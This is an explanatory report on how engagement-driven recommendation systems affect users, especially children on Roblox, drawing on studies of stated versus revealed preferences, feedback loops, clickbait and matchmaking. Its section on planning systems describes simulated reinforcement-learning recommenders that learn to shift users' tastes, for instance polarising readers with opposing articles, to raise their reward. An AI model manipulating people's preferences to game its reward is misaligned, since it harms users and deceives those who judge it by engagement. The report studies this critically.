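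The participants were paid online workers, and 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. The ranking also influences whom people follow, so it had some effect on the chronological feed too.

A newer study suggests that some kinds of engagement are better guides than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 how much they cared about values such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts these users followed. The correlation between users' own values and those in the posts was 0.30, on a scale where 1 means the same order of priority and −1 means the reverse order. The correlation between users' own values and those that X's ranking promoted was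 −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though a replication found a slightly positive figure for Republicans.

Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies hardly did, and among Democrats, replies had a slightly negative correlation with those values. People often reply because they disagree. Epstein and colleagues note that the code Twitter released in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so a user who argued with posts she disliked may have been shown more of them. They have not tested this explanation causally. They also have little data on users' own engagement, with 961 actions by 149 people, of which only 6.8% were replies.

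### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, looked for self-control problems in what people did as well as what they said. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and used a phone app to record their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then randomised two treatments separately.

In one experiment, researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of certain apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes a day less. This is evidence of habit, since using the apps less for a while made people use them less later.

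The second treatment let people set daily limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most people could not immediately override them. Limits were optional, but 78% of people set ones that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limit feature for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they expected to stop when they wanted to.

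Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Habit makes this figure larger than the 22 minutes that limits saved, since using the apps too much today increases the desire to use them tomorrow. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, such as how habits fade. The sample was not representative of American adults, and adjusting for that made the estimate larger. But the researchers guided people through setting limits, and they expect that the feature alone would have had less effect.

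The excess varies widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, puts it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Applying the same discount to everyone's viewing time would therefore be wrong for most people.

The experiment shows that hours are a biased measure of what people want, so a platform that ranks by hours builds that bias into its rankings. It doesn't show how much of the 31% recommenders cause, because it didn't vary any rankings. Web browsers were among the six apps, and some of the excess would probably remain with chronological feeds.

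### Are stated preferences any better?

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers, partly because people can give a respectable answer without having to act on it. A woman who says she wants documentaries but spends every evening watching celebrity quarrels may simply enjoy the quarrels and be embarrassed about it. Similarly, the researcher who left *Lawrence of Arabia* unwatched for four months may never have much wanted to see it, and may only have liked the idea of being someone who did. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the reflective system is right about a person's welfare.

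This is a good reason not to rank by survey answers alone. Milli and colleagues' re-ranked feed is another, since people asked to see less from their political opponents. Ratings can also reflect temptation, as they do in Anwar and colleagues' model. But the objection is weaker against the phone experiment, where people gave up money and access to their apps. Setting a limit was behaviour too, and it conflicted with what they would otherwise have done the next evening. The limit is better evidence of what they wanted, because they chose it with time to think and kept it for weeks. Some may have wanted to please the researchers, though that is less likely to explain why they kept renewing their limits for three months.

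The objection is stronger for people who are content with their habits, and about 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones. People can also return to something because it is valuable to them, as when they get better at a game and enjoy it more. Even people who use something more than they would like can be much better off with it. Allcott and colleagues' 2026 brief estimates the welfare lost to overuse at $20.3 billion a year across American social media users, while the studies it cites put the value of a single platform to its American users at between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year. Participants paid to cut their use reported better concentration, but the study found no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

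Allcott and colleagues suggest a more precise test than total hours. A feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it but use it when it is there, and merely engaging if they would choose in advance to keep it. Both kinds can add the same number of minutes. A platform could test a feature such as autoplay by letting users turn it off for the following week and counting how many do. It could also use survey answers in its ranking. Neither method would settle what is good for people whose tastes the recommendations have changed.

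### Why children's choices are weaker evidence

Milli and colleagues studied only adults, as did Allcott and colleagues. The phone experiment found similar effects among participants under 30, but their average age was 24, so it provides little evidence about a nine-year-old. The 2026 brief suggests that young people may form habits more easily and be less aware of their own self-control problems, which would increase the excess. It also notes that they may benefit more from social media, because they rely on it for entertainment and friendship.

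Even the better kinds of evidence about what adults want are hard to get for children. An adult who declines a time limit may be content with her use, but a child may decline because she has no settled view of how much playing is good for her. Asking her at the end of a session has the same problem. Adults in the experiment underestimated their future use by only about 4%. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform can detect harm only when a user stays away because she knows a visit will leave her worse off. A child who can't foresee losing sleep will keep coming back, and the platform will count her among its most satisfied players.

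Her choices also depend on other people. She may play a game she has tired of because her friends are there and she doesn't want to be left out. If her parents pay for her Robux, her spending is weak evidence of what a loot box is worth to her, because she gives up nothing else to buy it.

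## How recommendations change users and creators

A child's record of play also depends on what the platform has shown her, since she mostly picks from the games on her screen. Small differences can grow quickly in this feedback loop. Suppose a man's feed starts with equal shares of miracle-diet and cookery videos, and he clicks on 12% of the diet videos and 10% of the cookery videos. Out of 1,000 videos, that is 60 clicks on diet videos and 50 on cookery. If the system then divides the feed in proportion to clicks, diet videos get 60/110 of it, or 54.5%. Each round multiplies the odds of showing a diet video by 12/10 = 1.2. After ten rounds the odds are 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, and diet videos fill about 86% of his feed.

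In this example his tastes never change, and he still likes diet videos only slightly more than cookery. He loses most of his cookery videos, but the platform gains very little, because his overall click rate rises only from 11% to 11.7%.

Suppose the videos also make him more interested in diets, so that his click rate for them rises by half a percentage point each round, from 12% in the first round to 16.5% in the tenth. Diets then fill 97% of the feed after ten rounds. If his tastes stayed fixed, the feed would take about 19 rounds to reach that share. Somebody who sees only the final feed can't tell whether the system has learned his taste or changed it. A rising click rate suggests that the system changed his taste, but the rate could also rise because the system got better at choosing among diet videos.

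If engineers train a recommendation system to maximise engagement over months, it may score better by changing users' tastes than by catering to the tastes they already have.

### When tastes shift

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item grows when she clicks on it and shrinks when she ignores it. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, her interest in any item the system never stops showing her will become extreme, either positive or negative. This happens even if the system picks items at random, so the recommender affects only the speed.

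In the simulations, a system that knew the user's interests exactly narrowed them faster than two systems that had to learn them from clicks, and random recommendations narrowed them most slowly. More accurate prediction made the problem worse. A steady supply of new items helped, because the system could then limit how often it showed each one. These results assume that people become more interested in what they already like as they see more of it, so the model doesn't cover someone who gets sick of diet videos after watching twenty.

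In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated users, starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories. The simulated users accepted a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise chose for themselves, and the researchers retrained the recommender at intervals. Each user's choices became less varied over time with every recommender the researchers tried.

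*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), from the same group a few months earlier, reported that the feedback loop made individual users' purchases more varied. The newer paper attributes such findings to comparing users only at the end of a simulation. At that point, users who accept more recommendations can appear to make more varied choices, even though everyone's choices have been narrowing.

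The recommender probably did not cause all of this narrowing. How often the simulated users accepted recommendations mainly affected how varied their choices were at the start, and had little effect on the decline that followed. When these users chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from things they had often chosen before, which probably narrows their choices even without recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues also review experiments with real people, which had conflicting results. In some, recommendations broadened what individuals consumed, and in others they narrowed it.

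### Systems that plan ahead

A ranking that predicts the response to the next item has no reason to show a man something he will probably ignore. Reinforcement learning can give it one. This method trains a system to maximise the total reward over a series of recommendations:

total = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the first recommendation, such as a click, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count, with 0 meaning they don't count at all.

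Suppose a left-wing reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing him 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. But if five right-wing articles annoyed him so much that he then clicked on 60% of left-wing ones, showing him those five and then 25 left-wing articles would get 0.5 + 15 = 15.5 clicks. A system that maximizes only the next click would never do this, but one that weights later clicks almost as heavily as the next one could learn to do it by trial and error, without anybody at the firm intending it.

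Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing users' opinions in ways that increase its reward. They distinguish between a system that could learn to do this and one that has learned to. To test for tampering, they compare a system with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system is tampering. The test doesn't require intent, but it is broad enough to include a music service that gradually introduces a listener to jazz because she would come to love it.

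They then trained a system on five simulated users, who each got 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. For left-wing users, the system used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half it showed them mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse to right-wing users. It didn't try this on the centrist, because doing so wouldn't have gained more clicks.

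A much cruder system earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to the source with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a safer one was about as good. The result also suggests that a firm might lose little by ruling out the manipulative strategy.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a planning system gains from changing users' tastes, again with simulated users, whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. The researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

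| Recommender | Score by current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system got the most engagement, but its users came to choose things that their earlier selves would not have valued at all. An ordinary engagement report would include only the first column, so it would rank this system best. The one-step system also shifted tastes, though less. The penalty prevented most of the shift but reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the planning system without it, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the one-step system.

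Both papers show what a planning system can learn when changing users' tastes increases its reward, but neither shows that doing so increases reward on a real platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, though they based it on research on social media. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they write that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. Reinforcement learning is in commercial use. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to build it into its systems, and Carroll and colleagues mention work by YouTube and Meta.

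It is also unclear which changes in taste are bad. Carroll and colleagues treat the changes that would occur under random recommendations as natural, but admit that this is only an approximation. Penalizing any departure from someone's starting tastes would keep a nine-year-old interested in the same things at twelve. Leavy (2022), in *Inclusive Ethical Design for Recommender Systems*, argues that adolescents need particular attention because recommenders could change their interests in ways that neither they, their guardians nor the designers can foresee. The worry is reasonable, but Leavy's evidence that recommenders shift preferences is Carroll and colleagues' simulation, which had no real users.

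### Harm from harmless recommendations

Suppose a video site has removed every false cancer cure, but the man can still find them elsewhere. Each time he opens the site, he either clicks on a recommendation or goes off and finds something for himself. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, use a model like this to show how the site can still affect his exposure to harm. Three of the six researchers worked at Meta. In the model,

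P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × h

where h is the share of harmful items among the things he finds for himself.

The site might try to reduce harm by maximising P(click) − λ × P(harm), where λ sets how much harm counts. If a user's tastes are fixed, every extra click leaves him less time to find something harmful. The recommendations he is most likely to click are then also the safest, so the site will recommend the same videos whether λ is 0 or 1,000. A firm could truthfully say that its formula penalises harm, even though the penalty has no effect.

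The penalty matters once his tastes can change. Suppose the site can recommend harmless videos about either herbal teas or cycling. In the long run he would click on 84% of the tea recommendations and 83% of the cycling ones. When he doesn't click, he finds something for himself. But the tea videos gradually interest him in alternative medicine, until 25% of what he finds for himself is false cures, compared with 1% if the site recommends cycling. The chance of harm each time is therefore 16% × 25% = 4% with tea and 17% × 1% = 0.17% with cycling. A site that maximises clicks will recommend tea and make harm more than 20 times as likely, even though an audit of his feed would find no false cures.

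If the site accounted for the change in his tastes, any λ above about 0.26 would make it choose cycling. An obvious method is to find the best recommendations for his present tastes, work out how those recommendations would change his tastes, and repeat. Chee and colleagues prove that this can fail arbitrarily badly. The method treats his tastes as fixed at each step, so λ again has no effect. If he slightly prefers tea at first, the method recommends tea, calculates that he will like it more, and recommends it again.

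They got better results in tests by calculating how a small change in the recommendations would alter the user's eventual tastes, and then adjusting the recommendations accordingly. They estimated the tastes of 100 people from real film ratings and simulated their reactions to the recommendations. They counted a film as harmful if its IMDb parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence. For action films, compared with a ranking that assumed fixed tastes, the new method cut the chance of a harmful choice from 7.1% to 5.5% and raised clicks from 77.8% to 81.0%. It did better than that ranking on both measures in all five genres. Its advantage over the repeated method was less consistent. For fantasy films, the two did about equally well on harm, and the repeated method got slightly more clicks.

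Random recommendations did worst, with a 16.2% chance of harm for action films, because users clicked on fewer of them and more often looked for films on their own. This result assumes that the site contains nothing harmful, so a real platform can't use it to argue that more engagement is always safer. The method also requires data on what people watch elsewhere, which platforms often don't have.

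### How creators respond

All these models treat the catalogue as fixed, but people who make videos and games notice what gets recommended and make more of it. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations. Each can improve an item's quality, which takes a lot of effort, or add tricks such as a sensational headline, which take little. Both increase engagement, but viewers like quality and dislike tricks, and they skip anything that isn't worth their time.

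In a simple version with free tricks and identical viewers,

engagement = quality + tricks

value to the viewer = 1 + quality − tricks

The platform recommends the most engaging video that viewers won't skip. A creator who puts no effort into quality can add one unit of clickbait tricks before the video's value to viewers falls to zero. To add a second unit, he has to add one unit of quality. The best-made videos therefore also have the most clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever viewers are alike and tricks take some effort.

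They also looked for a correlation between tricks and quality in the Twitter survey data that Milli and colleagues had collected, measuring tricks by a tweet's anger and quality by its number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a poor measure of quality, though, because people may like a tweet for its anger, so the result could simply mean that angry tweets are popular.

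Engagement ranking can leave viewers worse off even when it leads creators to make better videos. In the simple version of the model, a video with one unit of quality and two of tricks is worth 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 to the viewer. If the platform recommended acceptable videos at random, creators would have no reason to add quality or tricks, and each video would be worth 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when viewers are identical and even an effortless video is worth something to them, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations. If there are two kinds of viewers with different tolerance for tricks, either method can be better for viewers.

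Quality can even fall when tricks take more effort. Suppose a creator has one unit of effort. If tricks take no effort, he puts it all into quality and adds two units of tricks. If a unit of tricks takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, the most engaging video he can make without losing viewers has only a third of a unit of quality and one and a third units of tricks. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did in 2023, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. But in this example the viewer doesn't benefit from the extra quality, because the extra tricks cancel it out.

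Quality can collapse when viewers differ a lot in how much they tolerate. Each creator then aims at one small group, and a small audience doesn't justify much effort. In some such cases, ranking by quality would produce more engagement than ranking by engagement does, so even a platform that cared only about engagement would do better to reward quality, if it could measure it.

Creators in the model add quality only because viewers would otherwise leave, and the model assumes that viewers can tell what a video is worth to them before they watch it. A viewer who can't tell a false cancer cure from a real treatment won't skip the false one, so its creator can put all their effort into making it look convincing. Similarly, Roblox publishes the signals it uses to rank games, and a game maker there has less reason to offset a manipulative daily reward with a better game if the players are too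 young to notice the manipulation.

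## How games are recommended to children

Roblox is the best case for studying how games reach children, because it has many young users and publishes the signals its recommendations use. On an average day in the second quarter of 2026, 123 million people used it. According to Roblox's *Q2 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026), 35% of the users who had completed an age check by the end of June were under 13, 38% were 13 to 17, and 27% were adults. If other users had similar ages, about 43 million children under 13 used Roblox each day.

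Roblox's figure for the share of its daily users who are minors is rough, because only 57% of daily users had completed an age check. The checks use either an estimate of age from the user's face or an identity document, according to Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026). The company warns that users who have completed a check may not be typical. It estimates that 60% of minors had completed one, slightly more than users in general, so the true share of minors may be slightly lower. Even so, the checks showed a younger user base than self-reported ages did, according to Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The company estimates that about 30% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use Roblox every day, according to Mobilegamer.biz.

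Most of these children choose games from the home page. Roblox said in a March 2024 statement of principles that the home page accounted for more than 90% of traffic, and the page with charts and trending games for under 5%. The home page has rows for games the user has already played, sponsored games and games picked by staff. The most relevant row here is "Recommended for You", which the recommender fills from a catalogue of millions of games. The catalogue is growing quickly. Build, a Roblox tool that turns written prompts into games, had produced more than 70,000 published games by October 2026, although it was available in only four countries.

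### How a game gets onto the home page

Retrieval picks out games that a user might enjoy, based on engagement, spending and how many players come back. A game can get noticed sooner if people reach it through adverts, search, friends or social media. The ranking that follows counts only players who first came to the game through Recommended for You, so a game maker can't directly buy a higher rank. Roblox gives the example of a game that gets 10,000 players a day from recommendations and buys another 5,000 with adverts. Its recommendations stay about the same, as long as the first 10,000 behave as before.

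Roblox calls the next steps "explore" and "expand". It shows the game to some new users and watches what they do. If they play and spend enough, it recommends the game to more users like them. Otherwise, it is likely to show the game less. In August 2023, for example, the makers of the game LifeTogether bought adverts, which gave the system enough data to start ranking the game. They kept updating it, it became popular on TikTok and YouTube at Christmas, and Roblox recommended it more widely as players' engagement rose.

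This method can find an audience for a small, little-known game, but it can also find the players on whom a sales technique works best, such as children who buy a lot of loot boxes.

Roblox divides its ranking signals into two levels of priority:

| Priority | Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | Play-through rate | How often users play the game after seeing it in Recommended for You |
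| Most important | First-play bounce rate | How often new players leave within one minute, or within one to three minutes; counts against the game |
| Most important | Play days | Number of different days on which a user plays |
| Most important | Playtime | Time spent in the game, up to 60 minutes a day |
| Important | Intentional co-play days | Days on which a user comes back to play with friends |
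| Important | Qualified play sessions | Sessions long enough to rule out accidental clicks and quick exits |
| Important | Spend days | Number of different days on which a user spends Robux |
| Important | Robux spent | Amount a user spends |

All of these are averages or rates, so a game with 500 devoted players can do as well as one with 5 million. Roblox doesn't publish the weights, so game makers know that play days have more influence than spend days, but not how much more. It also hasn't explained how it uses these averages to rank games differently for each user.

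### Why Roblox now looks at 28 days

Until 2026, Roblox measured playing, spending and co-play over a player's last seven days. In June, it announced that it would use 28 days, split into the first day, days 2 to 7 and days 8 to 28. Roblox's *Recommended For You Algorithm Improvements That Better Value Long-Term Retention* explains that an older signal had combined the decision to try a game with whether the player stayed, and that the company now measures these separately, as the play-through and bounce rates.

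Roblox's *Optimizing Discovery* explains that the seven-day figures were meant to predict which games would keep their players. In tests, however, Roblox found that giving short-term engagement too much weight favoured games with exciting thumbnails but little substance. These displaced games that people would have played for longer, which reduced long-term retention and even engagement itself. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The new version increased both daily users and engagement in tests.

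The change also cost Roblox money. On an earnings call in July, Roblox (2026) reported that spending had fallen, mainly among American users under 13, because the home page was showing fewer games that emphasized short-term monetization. Naveen Chopra, the chief financial officer, described A/B tests against the older ranking. Players on the new version immediately spent less per hour, but they were soon more likely to keep coming back and played for more hours. Chopra expected the extra players to make up for the lost spending eventually. He based this on a few weeks of data from each test and would not say when spending would recover.

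These tests are the best evidence that Roblox's ranking affects how much its users spend, since the company changed the ranking for one group and spending per hour fell. It is unclear how much of the drop among children came from the ranking, because Roblox gave no figures from the tests. It attributed the shortfall first to players moving on from the big hits of 2025, and said the new ranking added to it. Still, the old ranking had probably been directing young children for some time to games that made more money from them per hour.

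On the previous earnings call, chief executive David Baszucki partly blamed a fall in Roblox's app-store ratings on recommendations that were "weighted more towards monetization", MarketBeat reported. According to Stock Alarm's fuller account, the company also blamed age checks and reduced chat, and suggested that lower ratings might be deterring new users. This suggests that unhappy customers can push a platform towards restraint, though here it took a drop in ratings.

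### The 60-minute cap

Roblox's playtime signal counts at most 60 minutes per user, per game, per day. Roblox introduced this limit before the 28-day change, "to foster sustainably fun sessions". Children can still play for longer, but the extra time is not counted.

The limit also changes which playing habits are most valuable to a game maker. If a girl plays for two hours on each of five days, only five of her ten hours count. If she plays for half an hour on each of twenty days, all ten hours count, and she adds twenty play days instead of five. The limit therefore removes a reason to design games for long sessions, but favours games that children open every day. This probably helps children get to bed on time. It does less for a child who feels she has to log in daily, or for one who spends an hour on each of three games in a day, since all three hours count.

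### Two games with the same playing time

Consider two racing games that are identical except that the second sells a new chance-based item each day, available only until midnight. Suppose that over 28 days the average player spends ten hours in either game. In the first she plays for an hour on ten days, buys one car and spends 100 Robux. In the second she looks in on twenty days for half an hour each, buys the daily item on six of them and spends 600 Robux. The figures are invented, but each signal would move in a predictable direction:

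- Play days rise from 10 to 20, and qualified play sessions probably double too.
- Spend days rise from 1 to 6, and Robux spent from 100 to 600.
- Playtime stays the same, by assumption.
- Play-through and bounce rates need not change, because a new player makes both decisions before the daily item has had much effect.
- Co-play days might rise if friends come back together to compare what they got, or stay the same.

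The second game does at least as well as the first on every signal, so it should rank higher as long as Roblox gives some positive weight to the signals that rose. Most of its advantage could come from play days, which are in the top level. Removing both spending signals would not remove the advantage from play days.

The result depends on players staying. If they tire of the daily item and leave in the third week, the second game's play days and playtime for days 8 to 28 will fall. The new ranking reflects that drop, which the old one would have missed. The June change therefore reduces the reward for games that exhaust their players within a month, but not for games whose players keep returning because they dislike missing an item.

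The maker of the second game also gains twice from each sale, because players' spending is income and gives Roblox a reason to show the game to more people, who may spend as well. Roblox's *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026) puts a creator's usual share of spending inside games at 26.6%. Since June, creators have earned 37.8% on spending by American adults who have completed an age check, if the game uses a newer type of avatar. A dollar at the higher rate is worth 42% more to the creator than a dollar from a child. This gives creators a reason to make games for adults, but a creator whose players are mostly ten-year-olds still earns the most by selling to them.

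Roblox tells creators in its guide that better monetization "directly enhances" their recommendation signals. It also recommends notifications to bring back players who have stopped playing. If a player first found the game on the home page, a notification about today's item could presumably bring them back for another day and raise the game's average number of play days.

### What Roblox hasn't published

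It isn't clear whether the weights differ by age. Early in 2026 Roblox was testing rankings tailored to particular groups of users, and by July it was using data from age checks to refine its recommendations for different age groups. It could use that data to ignore spending when it ranks games for a seven-year-old, or to find the games seven-year-olds spend most on. Roblox says the aim is to show each age group relevant games, but Chopra also told investors that targeting by age and region should help reduce the loss of revenue. That loss was concentrated among children under 13, so recovering it could mean getting more money from them. The revenue could also come from older players, or from children who stay longer and spend no more per hour.

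Roblox uses age to limit which games a child can be shown. Since June 2026, accounts for younger users have given access to a restricted catalogue, which had grown to about 30,000 games by late July. Content ratings largely determine which games it includes. Roblox hasn't said that it ranks the games in this catalogue differently for children.

The published signals also don't measure regret or compulsive play. The only negative signal is the bounce rate, which counts players who leave within three minutes. A child who plays until midnight every night, or who cries over wasting a month's pocket money, doesn't lower the game's score unless she then plays or spends less. Roblox does hold back games for other reasons, such as titles that promise free Robux, misleading thumbnails, and copying existing games. These rules mostly concern how honestly and originally a maker presents a game, so a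 truthfully advertised loot box doesn't break them.

Users can mark a recommendation as "Not Interested", but this doesn't appear on the list either. In the replies to the June announcement, someone who had played Roblox for nearly 18 years complained that they marked every "brainrot" game (a genre built on absurd internet memes) this way and still got new ones. Another player said they couldn't filter these games out. A few forum posts aren't enough to judge how well the button works in general. Roblox may well use it to adjust one person's home page without counting it against the game for anyone else.

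### Do return visits and spending show that a game is good?

In 2024, Roblox wrote that it judged how much people love a game "by how much time and money they spend on it". In 2026, it said that players returning over time, bringing friends and spending money was "strong evidence" of a meaningful experience.

This view has some merit. The novelty of a bad game has usually worn off after four weeks, and players have millions of other games to choose from, so someone who still opens the same one on day 28 probably gets something out of it. Roblox also accepted lower revenue to favour games with this kind of following, which it would have been unlikely to do if it cared only about immediate sales.

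The evidence Roblox gives for its spending signals is weaker. In tests, it found that users who play, spend and meet friends more often are more likely to stay on the platform long term. Keen players do more of everything, so this doesn't show that getting a child to spend makes her like a game more. Even if spending did cause her to stay, that could be because she doesn't want to lose what she bought. Items bought in a Roblox game are often useful only in that game, which gives her a reason to return even after she stops enjoying it.

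Roblox checks one kind of engagement against another. It validates short-term signals by testing whether they predict long-term retention, and it values long-term retention because, according to its July letter, this increases "the lifetime value of our users". Neither step involves asking players what they think. The adults in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment also came back to their apps every day, yet most chose to limit their use when they could.

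In 2024, Roblox said it would add a more direct measure, "degree of joy", such as the share of players who give a game a thumbs-up. In June 2026 it published what it called the full list of signals, which included no such measure. A nine-year-old's thumbs-up is poor evidence that a game is good for her, but the measure would at least not rise automatically when she played or spent more.

### App stores, adverts and virtual worlds

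Children also find games through app stores. Apple and Google both publish charts of the most downloaded games and of those that earn the most. On the earnings chart, a game with 100,000 players who pay $10 each ranks above one with 900,000 players who pay $1 each, because it earns $1 million and the other earns $900,000. This chart gives extra publicity to games that are good at making money, though it can't be used to target a child who spends a lot, because everyone in a country sees much the same chart.

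Adverts create a similar advantage, since a company can pay more for a new player if it expects to earn more from her. On Roblox, more than 70% of the 100 games with the highest player spending ran sponsored adverts in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mobilegamer.biz. Part of the reason is surely that successful games have money for advertising. The adverts then bring in more players and get the game considered sooner for recommendations, even though those players don't count in the ranking. Some games also give players virtual rewards for watching video adverts. More than a fifth of these games got over 10% of their in-game earnings from advertising.

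Children may soon also find games through short videos. Roblox is adding a feed of clips called Moments to its home page, where users can watch somebody play a game and then join it with one tap. The company is starting with users aged 16 and over in a few countries and plans to extend the feed to younger users.

Meta has described how it recommends virtual worlds, the games and social spaces in its Horizon Worlds app. As of April 2025, the system predicted how long the user would spend in the app that session, whether she would click on a world, and whether she would stay in it for at least five minutes. It also removed worlds rated 18+ for certain age groups. Meta lists only its more significant predictions, so there may be others. The listed ones don't include spending, but they all concern the coming visit rather than whether the user returns the following week. Roblox found that this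 kind of short-term ranking harms retention.

### Opponents and offers inside games

Once a child is in a game, other software may decide whom she plays against and what she is offered. Most competitive games try to match players of similar skill, on the assumption that people prefer a fair match. In 2017 Chen, Xue and colleagues, including researchers at the games company Electronic Arts, challenged this assumption in *EOMM: An Engagement Optimized Matchmaking Framework*. Their system uses each player's recent results to estimate how likely she is to quit after a win or a loss, and chooses the pairs that keep the most people playing.

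In an example with invented probabilities, a matchmaking system has four players to pair. Two are good but have lost several matches in a row, and each has a 6% chance of quitting after another loss and a 2% chance after a win. The other two are weaker, and each has a 3% chance of quitting whether they win or lose. If the system pairs equals, the expected number who quit is 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.14. If it pairs each good player with a weaker one, and the good player wins 80% of the time, the good player's chance of quitting falls to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%. The expected number who quit is then 0.116, so a system that minimizes quitting will choose the unfair matches. The weaker players lose four times out of five, but this doesn't affect the pairing because losing doesn't make them more likely to quit.

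Chen, Xue and colleagues proved that matching players by skill is best for engagement only under special conditions. In simulations based on data from an Electronic Arts game, their own matching method kept more players than matching by skill did. The simulations aren't evidence that any company uses the method on live players.

Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, went further in a patent granted the same year, *System and Method for Driving Microtransactions in Multiplayer Video Games*. The patent describes matching a new player with an expert who owns an item she might want, so that she sees how well it works and buys it. After she bought it, the system could put her in a match where the item is particularly effective, so that she would feel she had spent her money well and be more likely to buy something else.

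When the patent attracted attention in 2017, Activision said that a research team separate from its game studios had filed the application in 2015, and that no game used the method. In 2024 it told Call of Duty players that the money they spend has no effect on matchmaking. No public evidence contradicts this. But such a system would be very hard for a player to detect, because she sees only her own matches and cannot know whom she would otherwise have faced.

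Roblox's matchmaking mainly chooses which copy of a game a user joins. In 2024 the company named connection speed, language, age and friendships among its signals, and didn't mention spending. Within a game, the maker can set the rules for choosing opponents and special offers. Roblox is developing an AI agent that will recommend A/B tests to makers to improve engagement, retention and monetization. Makers who had to guess which offers children would buy could then use its suggestions to decide what to try next.

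## What is known about harm to children from games

The World Health Organization (WHO) recognises gaming disorder when someone has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing as much or more despite the harm it does. The pattern must also seriously impair the person's life, for example at school or in the family, and normally last at least 12 months. The WHO doesn't use hours of play to distinguish a child with the disorder from one who just likes a game.

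By this definition, a child who plays for four hours a day but sleeps well, keeps up at school and stops when he means to does not have the disorder, while a child who plays for two hours may well have it if she is failing at school because of gaming and has tried to stop and can't. The WHO uses a separate term, "hazardous gaming", for play that may harm the player or others but falls short of a disorder. A child can lose sleep or waste her birthday money on games without coming close to a diagnosis.

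### How many children have gaming disorder

A summary of 51 reviews estimated that 6–10% of adolescents and young adults worldwide have gaming disorder (Nagata, Helmer and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*). Yearly surveys of Germans aged 10 to 17 found rates of 2.9% in 2019, 6.5% in 2023 and 3.9% in 2024 (Busch, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026, *Epidemiology of adolescent gaming disorder*). Estimates from individual studies of all ages range from 0.7% to 27.5% (Poon, Soh and colleagues, 2026, *Global Prevalence of Internet Gaming Disorder*).

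The estimates differ partly because studies use different criteria. Many use the American Psychiatric Association's criteria for "internet gaming disorder", which it lists as a condition for further study. A diagnosis requires significant distress or impairment and five of nine symptoms, which include lying about gaming and playing to escape a bad mood. Two people can therefore qualify with only one symptom in common. The WHO's definition requires all three of its core features and tends to give lower figures, which is probably one reason the German figures are low.

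The estimated rate also depends on whom researchers survey. One meta-analysis that Poon and colleagues cover put it at 6.4% among gamers and 3.1% in the general population. Another, which Nagata and colleagues cover, found 3.05% worldwide, but 1.96% when it used only studies with stricter sampling. The 1.96% estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.19% to 17.12%.

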